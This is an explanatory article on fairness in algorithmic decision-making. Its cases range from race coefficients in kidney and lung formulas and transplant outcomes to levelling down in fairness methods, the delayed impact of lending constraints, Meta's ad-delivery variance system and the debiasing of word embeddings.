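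Lazri and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which the inputs must have the same distribution in both groups. Some banks aim for this by having a compliance team hold the sensitive data and giving the team that trains the models only inputs from which it should not be able to deduce that data. A model trained on inputs that meet the rule automatically satisfies demographic parity. In the insurance example, engine size would become useless and everyone would pay €700. On three public datasets, Lazri and colleagues found that a classifier already subject to fairness constraints could typically keep its accuracy when its inputs were changed to meet the rule. Deleting the inputs related to group membership, as in Lin and Booth's COMPAS test, is cruder and can reduce accuracy far more.

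### Women's risk scores and diabetes screening

COMPAS scores do not take a defendant's sex into account, but women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that in Broward County, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Across the scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower.

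A judge who detains everybody above a given score therefore holds women to a stricter standard than men. If the court took sex into account, it could detain fewer people, particularly women, with no loss of public safety. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted in 2016 that considering gender can make the scores more accurate. Part of the difference between men and women could be label bias, if police are less likely to arrest women for the same conduct.

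In the same county, by contrast, adding race to a risk model that already used the rest of the record did not make its predictions more accurate, so a court can leave race out without losing accuracy.

In diabetes screening, leaving race out does make decisions worse. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use survey data on about 15,000 US adults and a proposed rule to test anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. Asian patients have diabetes more often than White patients of the same age and body mass index. A model that uses only age and body mass index gives both groups a risk estimate close to the average, which is too low for Asian patients and too high for White patients. A predicted risk of 1.5% corresponds to a true risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. As a result, some Asian patients miss a test they would have wanted, and some White patients take one they don't need.

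Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a characteristic adds information about people near the cut-off, no rule that ignores it can do as well as the best rule that uses it. Citing work by Coots and colleagues, they add that the loss from ignoring it is sometimes smaller than one might expect. One reason is that most of the decisions that change are close calls.

They also see drawbacks in using race or sex. Doctors and the public may take a race-specific risk score as evidence of inherent differences between races, when the gap in diabetes probably has both environmental and genetic causes. Separate scores for men and women could reduce trust in the courts.

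### Kidney function

In the diabetes example, including race raised the minority group's estimated risk. In the standard formulas for kidney function, including race made Black patients look healthier, so removing it had the opposite effect on their care.

Doctors rarely measure kidney function directly. They estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, using a formula whose result is called the eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate). A US patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the eGFR falls to 20 or when dialysis starts. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026), the first widely used formula, published in 1999, included a race coefficient that raised the estimate for every Black patient by 21%. The reason given was that Black people have more muscle on average, which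 Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception without evidence. A later formula raised the estimate by 16%, and another, which also used the blood protein cystatin C, raised it by 8%.

With the 16% coefficient, a Black patient whose eGFR would otherwise be 18 gets a result of 20.9 and does not qualify. To qualify, the patient's kidneys have to deteriorate until the unadjusted eGFR is about 17.2. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* measured this delay in a group of Black patients with chronic kidney disease. The coefficient raised their eGFR by 4.8 on average. Without it, their eGFR fell below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner.

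In 2021 a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended a new equation. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* explains that the developers refitted the equation without the race variable instead of just deleting the race coefficient. Deleting the coefficient, which raised Black patients' estimates by 16%, would have lowered those estimates by about 14% and left other patients' estimates unchanged. Refitting lowers Black patients' estimates by less and raises other patients' estimates. More Black patients then meet the threshold for a diagnosis of kidney disease, and fewer other patients do.

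Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, found that on average it slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in others. The errors go in opposite directions because the equation's estimates are again pulled towards the pooled average.

The old coefficient's effect on accuracy seems to depend on how ill the patient is. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* compared estimates with direct measurements and found that, near the transplant threshold, estimates with the coefficient were too high and matched the measurements less well than those without it. An earlier study of the same patients covered the whole range of kidney function and found larger errors without the coefficient. A single multiplier for all Black patients can be roughly right on average but wrong near the threshold for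 joining the transplant waiting list.

### Transplants after the change

The US transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function from 27 July 2022. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the ban with the two years after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
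| Black patients' share of all kidney transplants | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Black recipients who got a transplant before starting dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |

Black candidates' chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. But Asian candidates' chance rose just as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%, although no formula had inflated their estimates because of race, so something else must have contributed. Deaths on the waiting list also fell in every group, though Li cautions that the decline may be unrelated to the ban.

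A second policy overlapped with the ban. From January 2023, the network required hospitals to find Black candidates whom the old formulas had delayed and restore their lost waiting time. Khazanchi and colleagues tested the policy's effect in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They studied 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black, and found that 21,119 people had regained time by June 2025, according to HealthDay. The median gain was 1.7 years, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change, then levelled off.

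Waiting time only determines a candidate's place in the queue, so moving some people up must move others down. Yet HCPLive (2026) reports that the researchers found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for other candidates. The growing supply of kidneys probably helped. Li's figures show about 5,300 more transplants in the two years after the ban than in the two years before.

Restoring waiting time depended on old laboratory results. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 274 Black candidates were eligible for a review, but only 109 regained any time. For another 104, the hospital could not find a test from the right period. Of the rest, 26 had left the list, 26 had already received a transplant and nine had died. The 109 candidates regained between one month and 21 years, 2.7 years on average. A separate analysis reported by CU Anschutz found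 that about 32% of Black candidates' listings nationally received an adjustment in the first year.

The choice of race-free equation matters too. In UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds*, the researcher Elaine Ku says that racial differences in waiting time before dialysis remained under the new equation that combines creatinine with cystatin C, but not under the one that uses creatinine alone. Earlier work led by Ku found that access might be more equal still if Black patients were listed at a slightly higher level of kidney function than White patients, which would bring race back into the rules to equalise outcomes.

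### Lung function

A lung test compares how much air a person can blow out with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Until recently the expected amount also depended on race and was lower for Black people. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of equations called GLI Global. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that these equations are a weighted average of the old race-specific ones, and that "race neutral" means only that doctors no longer choose an equation by race.

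In an invented example, healthy members of one group blow out 4.0 litres and healthy members of another blow out 3.4, so the average of the two is 3.7. When that average replaces the separate group figures, someone in the second group who blows out 3.0 litres drops from 88% of the expected amount to 81%, and someone in the first group who blows out 3.3 litres rises from about 83% to 89%. The 3.0-litre result now looks more worrying and the 3.3-litre result less so, although neither person's lungs have changed.

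Real patients' results change the same way. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied both sets of equations to the same Black and White people. With the race-neutral equations, the number of Black people whose results suggested restriction, meaning reduced lung volume, rose by nearly 40%. More than 10% of all Black people tested were newly given that reading, and the severity rating went up for more than 20%. Other studies have found fewer abnormal results among White patients, according to *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*.

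A lower reading can lead to earlier treatment or a larger disability payment, but it can also disqualify someone from a job with a minimum standard for lung function, such as firefighting. The effects are reversed for white workers, so some become eligible for such jobs and some lose part of a disability payment.

### The clinical dispute

Opponents of race coefficients argue that if healthy-looking Black volunteers had smaller lung volumes partly because of polluted air or poor housing, setting a lower expected value for Black patients counts that damage as normal. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* accepts that genetic ancestry contributes to differences in lung function, but says that race can't substitute for ancestry and that environmental exposures matter too.

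The case for leaving out race is strongest for lung function, because researchers have checked the results against what later happened to patients. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) reports that low lung function goes with higher mortality whatever the patient's race. It also cites evidence that race-adjusted equations are no better at predicting clinical events or complications after surgery, and that they may hide emphysema in Black patients. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* finds growing evidence that the new equations predict breathlessness, walking distance, quality of life and death at least as well as the old ones. These findings mostly concern simple breathing tests. The equations for total lung capacity and gas exchange come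 from White populations, so a hospital that applies them to everyone is using a White reference rather than a pooled average.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson argue that including race in some formulas can correct for poor data, a reason to keep it that doesn't depend on race having a biological effect. Doctors use family history to predict colorectal cancer, but records of family history are less reliable for Black patients. In their data, a model without race underestimated Black patients' risk, and adding race put more of them in the high-risk group that would qualify for screening. Obermeyer also led the study of the health score that used cost as a stand-in for need, so concern about racial bias can lead a researcher to favor either keeping race in a formula or removing it.

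Whether removing race from a model helps the group it is supposed to protect depends on two things. The first is whether race raises or lowers the model's estimate of the group's need or risk. In the kidney and lung formulas, race lowered Black patients' apparent need, so removing it gave them more care. In the diabetes and cancer models, it raises their estimated risk, so removing it means less screening. The second is whether race improves the prediction of the outcome that matters to patients once the other inputs are known. It apparently does for diabetes but not for most lung outcomes, and for kidneys it depends on the stage of the disease.

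A better measurement can make it matter less whether a model may use race or sex. Adding cystatin C to the kidney formula as a second input reduced the race coefficient from 16% to 8%, because the formula then relied less on creatinine.

### Blind to the group but trained to equalise

Deleting a characteristic such as race or sex often leaves a gap in outcomes between groups. Fairness penalties and adversarial training let a developer work to close that gap without using the characteristic in any decision. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show how this can go wrong.

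They simulated 2,000 job candidates. Men had about 11 years of experience on average and women about five. Past employers had looked only at experience, and a candidate with roughly ten years had a 50% chance of being hired. The data also recorded hair length, which had not affected hiring but tended to be longer for women.

An ordinary model learned to hire people based on their experience. It matched 96% of the past decisions and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. The researchers then used an existing method to train a model that had to equalise the hiring rates without being given anyone's sex. It hired women at 105% of the rate for men, but accuracy fell to 74%. The new model favoured long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some less experienced men because theirs was long.

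When an insurer removes sex from its model, engine size takes over part of the effect of sex and restores the gap. A model that has to remove the gap without using sex must instead use proxies for sex to adjust its outputs. Because these proxies identify sex imperfectly, candidates who are typical of their sex get the intended adjustment, and the others get the wrong one.

Lipton and colleagues prove that separate cut-offs for each group are at least as accurate as any blind rule that hires the same share of each group. Separate cut-offs also keep the order of candidates within each group, so no woman loses her place to a less qualified woman. An employer can set them so that every woman the original model would have hired is still hired. But the employer has to use each candidate's sex to make the decision, which the blind method was meant to avoid.

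If the remaining inputs reveal everyone's sex exactly, a sufficiently flexible blind model can reproduce the separate cut-offs perfectly. It then treats men and women differently without being given their sex. Lipton and colleagues also warn that developers have a bad incentive, because they can improve such a model by adding inputs that predict sex and have nothing to do with the job.

The researchers created the artificial hair-length data to make the problem visible. In a real model, the amount of reordering depends on how strongly the inputs correlate with group membership and how large a gap the model has to close.

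### Blocking some pathways and leaving others open

Another approach is to trace how a characteristic comes to be linked with the outcome, and remove only the links that somebody judges to be unfair. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish three kinds of link. For sex and salary, the direct effect is any difference in pay between men and women who are alike in everything else. The indirect effect runs through things that sex may influence, such as education, family status and type of work. A spurious association comes from background factors, such as age, that differ between men and women but are not caused by sex.

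The simplest version of their model has one direct and one indirect path. Let *X* be the group (0 or 1), *W* an intermediate factor such as occupation, and *Y* the outcome:

*W* = β*X* + noise

*Y* = α*X* + γ*W* + noise

The average gap in *Y* is α + βγ, where α is the direct effect and βγ is the indirect effect. To block the direct path, the developer estimates α and γ, drops α*X* and predicts from γ*W* alone, which leaves a gap of βγ. To block both paths, the developer must also drop *W*.

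Blocking the direct path keeps the coefficient of *W* at γ, whereas deleting *X* and retraining would make it absorb part of α, as in the formula for omitted variables. The European insurer could block the path by recording customers' sex when it trains the model and ignoring their sex when it sets prices. In the invented example, engine size has no effect of its own, so γ is zero and everyone pays the average of €700. If powerful cars did cause more accidents, their drivers would pay extra only for that added risk, and men would still pay more on average because more of them drive such cars.

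Whether a path is fair is a moral or legal judgement. Plecko and Bareinboim link this judgement to "business necessity", the idea in US employment law that an employer may use a factor that correlates with a protected characteristic if the job requires it. The method estimates how much accuracy a model loses when each path is blocked. On US census data about salaries, blocking the direct effect of sex reduced the gap the most per unit of accuracy lost, while blocking the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most.

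On the COMPAS data, the direct effect of race made almost no difference to the predictions, which fits the finding that a risk model for Broward County did not need race. Blocking the indirect effect, which runs through criminal history and the current charge, narrowed the gap between White and non-White defendants by about 5 points. The chance that the model ranks a reoffender above a non-reoffender also fell by about 12 points. Blocking the spurious association through age and sex narrowed the gap by 3 points and lowered that chance by 6 points.

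Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension when fairness means blocking causal paths from a characteristic such as race or sex to the prediction. They attribute the contrast with Rodolfa and colleagues' results to the choice of fairness criterion, because a perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds but breaks a rule that predictions must not reflect a real effect of the characteristic.

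The results depend on a diagram of what causes what, which the data cannot fully confirm. The standard version assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the group and the outcome, or both the intermediate factors and the outcome. Moving a variable from "background" to "intermediate" may change which differences count as unfair.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to the strictest version of the idea because it can force a college to ignore test scores. Under this version, each applicant must have the same chance of admission that they would have had, on average, if they had belonged to another race, allowing for every way in which race could have changed their test scores. For the applicant with the highest chance of admission, that chance must equal the average across all the people they might have been in the other group. None of those people has a higher chance, so the average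 can be that high only if they all have the same chance as the applicant. If every applicant might have had any test score under a different race, the same reasoning extends to everybody, and the college must admit all applicants with equal probability.

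## Who gains and who loses?

Demographic parity and equal opportunity each limit the difference between two groups' rates, but neither specifies how high the rates should be. A college, for example, treats every group equally whether it admits everyone, no one, or applicants chosen by lot. Two models can therefore have the same fairness score and very different effects on people.

In the loan example, the lender approves 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. It can equalise the approval rates by approving more applicants in B, fewer in A, or both.

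| | Loans in A and B | Repayers who get a loan in A and B | Defaulters who get a loan in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80 and 40 | 72 and 36 | 8 and 4 |
| Raise B | 80 and 80 | 72 and 52 | 8 and 28 |
| Lower A | 40 and 40 | 36 and 36 | 4 and 4 |
| Do both | 60 and 60 | 54 and 44 | 6 and 16 |

The gap in approval rates is zero in each of the last three rows, but lowering A's rate takes loans away from 36 people who would have repaid them and gives B no additional loans. This is called levelling down, which means reaching equality by making results worse for one group without improving them for another.

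Whether the last row involves levelling down depends on the lender's budget. If the lender has money for only 120 loans, it has to refuse 20 people in A to lend to 20 more in B. If it has plenty of money, refusing those 20 people is levelling down, because it helps nobody.

A lender that wants to make the most correct decisions raises B, while one that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lowers A.

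### How fairness methods level down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods often level down without anyone noticing. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that it flags 80 of every 100 white patients who will develop the disease, but only 60 of every 100 such Black patients. The hospital lowers the cut-off for Black patients until the system flags 70, and stops there because going further would cause too many false alarms.

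A method that enforces equal opportunity would close the remaining gap by raising the cut-off for white patients until the system flags only 70 in every 100 of those who will develop cancer, the same rate as for Black patients. Ten more in every 100 of these white patients would then miss their follow-up, and no Black patient would be better off.

Methods move both groups' cut-offs because they search for the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint. Moving a cut-off half as far reduces accuracy by only about a quarter as much. With two groups of equal size, moving both cut-offs half the distance therefore reduces accuracy by about half as much as moving one the whole way.

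Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Fairlearn's example applied Agarwal and colleagues' game-based method to the Adult census data. Enforcing any of three fairness criteria raised the rate for the worse-off group and lowered it for the better-off group. Reweighing in the IBM toolkit had the same effect on women and men in a set of German credit records.

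The balance can be very uneven: Zhang and colleagues' adversarial model narrowed its gap mostly by identifying fewer high-earning men.

Researchers often report only the gap between groups, which hides such losses. Reporting each group's rate before and after the override would reveal them.

### When every group does worse

In image recognition, a fairness method can make results worse even for the group it is supposed to help. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested several methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Their networks had to recognise attributes such as glasses or a smile, and the researchers compared results for people labelled male with those for everyone else. The table shows averages over 13 attributes.

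| | No constraint | Fairness penalty | Extra synthetic photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, better-served group | 73.9% | 56.1% | 74.1% |
| True positive rate, worse-served group | 61.3% | 52.3% | 59.8% |
| Gap | 12.5 points | 3.8 points | 14.3 points |
| Accuracy, less accurate group | 90.1% | 87.9% | 90.4% |

The penalty removed more than two-thirds of the gap, but the true positive rate fell by 9 points in the worse-served group and by almost 18 in the other.

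Zietlow and colleagues explain that a large network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly. It then makes hardly any errors on either group during training, so a penalty on the difference between the two groups' errors has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new photographs, because what the network learned about one group carries over to them less well. A method that doesn't address this can still narrow the gap by making the network worse for everyone. Simpler models make many errors on their training data, so a penalty can shift errors from one group to the other.

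The methods had different effects. One raised the true positive rate for both groups, although accuracy still fell slightly in each.

The researchers recommend collecting more data on the group with the worst results. As a substitute for new data, they generated synthetic photographs by blending real ones that shared an attribute. This raised accuracy for the less accurate group by only about 0.2 points, but every existing method they tested lowered it. The gap in true positive rates grew, however, so a developer who looked only at that gap would have preferred the penalty.

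### Setting a minimum for each group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. The developer decides, for example, that the system must catch at least 70% of future cancers in every group, and adjusts each group's cut-off until it does. Lowering the rate for white patients from 80% to 70% would not help meet this requirement, so the developer has no reason to do it.

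If the lender in the loan example must approve at least 60% of each group, it keeps its 80 loans in A and makes 20 more in B. It then gets 152 of 200 decisions right, compared with 136 if it makes 60 loans in each group. But the approval rates still differ by 20 percentage points, and someone has to justify the 60% minimum.

On the Adult dataset, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised women's rate of favourable predictions to match men's without lowering men's. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did, but it showed that the men's losses under the ordinary method were avoidable. When they raised women's rate only as far as ordinary parity would have, again leaving men's rate unchanged, the predictions were more accurate than under ordinary parity. These results were measured on the training data, so they show what is possible rather than how well either approach would work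 on new people.

Requiring a minimum true positive rate for every group can also go wrong, because approving everybody satisfies any minimum. This is one reason Zietlow and colleagues prefer to judge a model by its accuracy for the worst-served group. When the number of places is fixed, raising one group to the minimum still means taking places from another.

### Is equality worth having for its own sake?

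Strict egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself. For them, closing a gap improves the world in one respect even if nobody is better off. Most egalitarians also care about how well people live, so they can accept this and still think levelling down makes things worse overall. Critics reply that an outcome cannot be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.

Equality can also be valuable for what it leads to. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage. Gay couples gained no licences, but the county challenged their inferior status because it meant the decision as a temporary step towards giving them the right to marry. Jackson, Mississippi, also treated everyone the same when it closed all its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them, but its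 decision preserved the inferior status of Black residents.

A developer might have a similar strategic reason to level down. If a model works badly for a minority, withholding its full accuracy from the majority gives the developer a commercial reason to improve the model. Levelling down can also be fair in a competition, where one group's unearned advantage reduces another group's chances. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such reasons in principle, but object that developers rarely have them, because most levelling down in machine learning is accidental. The competitive argument is also weak in cancer screening, where missing one patient's tumour does not help anyone else.

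### What happens to borrowers after the loan

An approval can harm the applicant, because a default damages the borrower's credit record. Raising B to 80 loans means lending to 24 more people who will default, but the loan example has so far treated every approval as a benefit to the applicant.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this effect. The change in a group's average credit score after one round of lending is

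Σ π(*x*) τ(*x*) Δ(*x*),

where π(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, τ(*x*) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(*x*) is the average change in a borrower's score. If ρ(*x*) is the chance of repayment, then

Δ(*x*) = *c*₊ρ(*x*) + *c*₋(1 − ρ(*x*)),

where *c*₊ is the number of points gained by repaying and *c*₋, a negative number, is the change after a default.

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. In the loan example, a high scorer has a 90% chance of repaying, so a loan raises their score by 35 points on average. A low scorer has a 40% chance of repaying, so a loan lowers their score by 40 points on average.

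| Loans in B | Average change in B's credit scores |
|---|---|
| 20, all to high scorers | +7 |
| 40, all to high scorers | +14 |
| 60, including 20 to low scorers | +6 |
| 75, including 35 to low scorers | 0 |
| 80, including 40 to low scorers | −2 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. As a lender approves more applicants, starting with the best, the group's average change first rises and then falls. The group improves if the average change is positive, stagnates if it is zero and suffers "active harm" if it is negative. With 60 loans, B still improves, but less than it would without any constraint, which the researchers call "relative harm".

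In this model, a lender that only wants profit never causes active harm if its ratio of loss from a default to gain from a repayment is higher than the borrower's. The lender whose losses are four times its gains approves only people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, while borrowers here gain on average once their chance exceeds two-thirds. A fairness constraint can therefore help a group if it leads the lender to approve people between those two points. For example, someone with a 75% chance of repaying would gain 12.5 points on average. The loan example has no applicants in this range, so every extra loan in B lowers the group's average.

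The effect on B also depends on the groups' relative sizes. With equal groups, the lender that loses four times as much on a default meets demographic parity by approving fewer applicants in A, which leaves B's scores unaffected. If A has 1,000 applicants and B has 100, refusing people in A becomes too expensive, so the lender increases its loans to B to 80 instead, and B's average score falls by 2 points. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to the disadvantaged group at the other group's rate would lower its average score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever that group is a small enough part of the population.

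Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is always safer. With 1,000 applicants in A and 100 in B, equal opportunity would require 85 loans in B and lower B's average score by 4 points. Under other conditions, such as when two groups' scores differ only by a constant amount, equal opportunity can raise scores where demographic parity lowers them. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the lender already approves a larger share of the applicants who would repay in that group than in the other.

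Label bias makes a constraint more likely to help. In the earlier case of the careless clerk, B's low scorers actually repaid 75% of the time, so lending to 40 of them would raise B's average by 5 points instead of lowering it by 16. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a lender that underestimates a group's scores, because it lends too little to the group and so leaves more room for a constraint to help.

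The researchers also ran simulations with US credit scores from 2003, and the results matched the theory. But the researchers had to assume how much a loan would change a borrower's score, so the simulations are not evidence about what happened to real borrowers.

The model leaves out the long-run benefits of access to credit, because it covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal does the applicant no harm. But someone who is refused may have to borrow at a higher rate or give up a plan to start a business. Liu and colleagues show how to add this harm to the formula. In the example, if a refusal harmed a low scorer more than losing 40 points, the extra loans in B would be worthwhile despite the defaults.

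In a labour-market model by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, demographic parity in temporary jobs eventually leads to a fair outcome in permanent ones. The long-run effect of such a constraint therefore depends on whether a first loan or job gives people a lasting benefit, which a formula about credit scores cannot show.

A lender that can predict these effects can aim for them directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that keeps the chance of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a level the user chooses. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that methods of this kind estimate delayed effects from data on what happened after earlier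 decisions, so a lender has to follow its borrowers over time.

### A stricter constraint can hurt both groups

Hu and Chen reached a less hopeful conclusion about fairness constraints in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019). They measured a group's welfare by how many of its members receive the favourable decision, and examined what happens when a developer reduces the permitted gap between two groups.

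For example, suppose the lender that loses four times as much on a default may not use applicants' group membership. It approves all high scorers, so the gap between A and B is 40 points. If a regulator limits the gap to 20 points, the lender could comply by also lending to half of the low scorers in each group, but it would make a loss. It does better by refusing half of the high scorers, chosen at random.

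| Permitted gap | Loans in A | Loans in B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 80 | 40 |
| 20 points | 40 | 20 |
| 10 points | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each time the regulator tightens the limit, both groups get fewer loans, and at full parity the lender stops lending.

Hu and Chen prove that similar cases occur with support vector machines, models that separate favourable from unfavourable decisions with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Whenever the limit on the gap between the groups affects the model, tightening it worsens the model's fit to the data. As long as the limit still permits a gap, it can be tightened by some amount that benefits neither group, and in some cases both groups lose. Always preferring the model with the smaller gap therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle in economics, which holds that a change that makes everyone worse off cannot be an improvement.

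The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also counts every favourable decision as a gain. In Liu and colleagues' model, by contrast, refusing a loan would be the better outcome if the borrower was likely to default.

### Meta's housing advertisements

In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled a US Justice Department case about discriminatory advertising. Earlier research had found that Meta's advertising system could show an advertisement mostly to one race or sex even when the advertiser had targeted everyone. Under the settlement, Meta introduced a Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements, and later voluntarily extended it to job and credit advertisements.

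*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta measures differences in an advertisement's delivery between groups. Meta first calculates a baseline, which is each group's share of all advertisements shown to the targeted audience in the past 30 days. It compares this with each group's share of the new advertisement's views. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each make up 50% of the baseline but receive 40% and 60% of the views, the variance is 10%. Users state their own gender, while Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

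To reduce the variance, Meta changes how much it bids for each view on the advertiser's behalf. Advertisements compete in an auction according to

bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score.

Suppose an advertiser bids $10 for a click, and Meta's model predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 20 cents when the viewer is a woman and 10 cents when the viewer is a man, so it would beat a rival worth 15 cents only when the viewer is a woman. Doubling the bid for men would make delivery equal by showing the advertisement to both groups, while halving the bid for women would make it equal by showing it to neither. Meta's system can raise or lower bids. It adjusts them using a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of variance, without receiving the viewer's race or gender.

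Under the settlement, 91.7% of housing advertisements with 1,000 or more views must have a variance of at most 10% by gender, and 81% must have a variance of at most 10% by estimated race. The settlement sets no minimum for how many people must see the advertisements.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each with a budget of $20 for one day. They declared one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. The advertisements were really for other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses, because Meta does not allow undeclared housing advertisements.

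The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But on average the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. Each pair had to use two different audiences to keep its advertisements from competing with each other, so rival bids may explain some of the difference in any one pair.

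The system had a much weaker effect outside housing. Without it, 60–65% of the people who saw the hair product advertisement were Black. The share was 43–44% when the researchers declared the advertisement as housing, but still 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit advertisement.

Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement's measure because it counts views instead of people. Showing an advertisement once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. The measure also gives small and large campaigns the same weight. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so a company could meet the target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The audit does not show that Meta did this.

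As an alternative, the researchers divided the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each. In most of the 36 comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. At least part of the lost reach therefore came from Meta's design rather than from the goal of equal delivery. However, splitting the budget does not guarantee equal views, and whoever runs the campaigns must know or estimate each person's race and gender.

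## Does training against a stereotype remove it or hide it?

Meta's system adjusts bids without changing the model that predicts who will click. Developers of language systems have often tried the harder task of removing an association a system has learned from text. It is difficult to tell whether they have succeeded, because a system can stop producing a stereotype in the situations they test but still produce it in others.

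### Subtracting gender from word vectors

An early and influential attempt to remove stereotypes dealt with word embeddings, a standard component of language software in the 2010s. An embedding represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

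They removed such associations in four steps:

1. Take ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", and subtract one vector from the other in each pair.
2. Find the single direction that best accounts for the ten differences. This is the gender direction *g*, a vector of length 1.
3. For each word that ought to be neutral, subtract the part of its vector *w* that lies along *g*, which leaves *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*. Then stretch the result back to length 1.
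4. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both.

The product *w*·*g* comes from multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender component.

Here is the third step with invented vectors of three numbers, where the first number is the gender component:

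| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| captain | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

None of the three words now leans towards "she" or "he". The same kind of product measures how similar two words are. It rises from 0.02 to 0.60 for "nurse" and "captain", but falls only from 0.87 to 0.80 for "nurse" and "receptionist".

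Bolukbasi and colleagues used the real embedding to generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he", and asked US crowd workers to rate them. The workers judged 19% stereotyped before the change and 6% after. To complete the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the new one returned "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

The researchers knew that gender could also link two neutral words. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". "Receptionist" dropped down the list after the change, but they had no objective measure of how much of this indirect bias remained.

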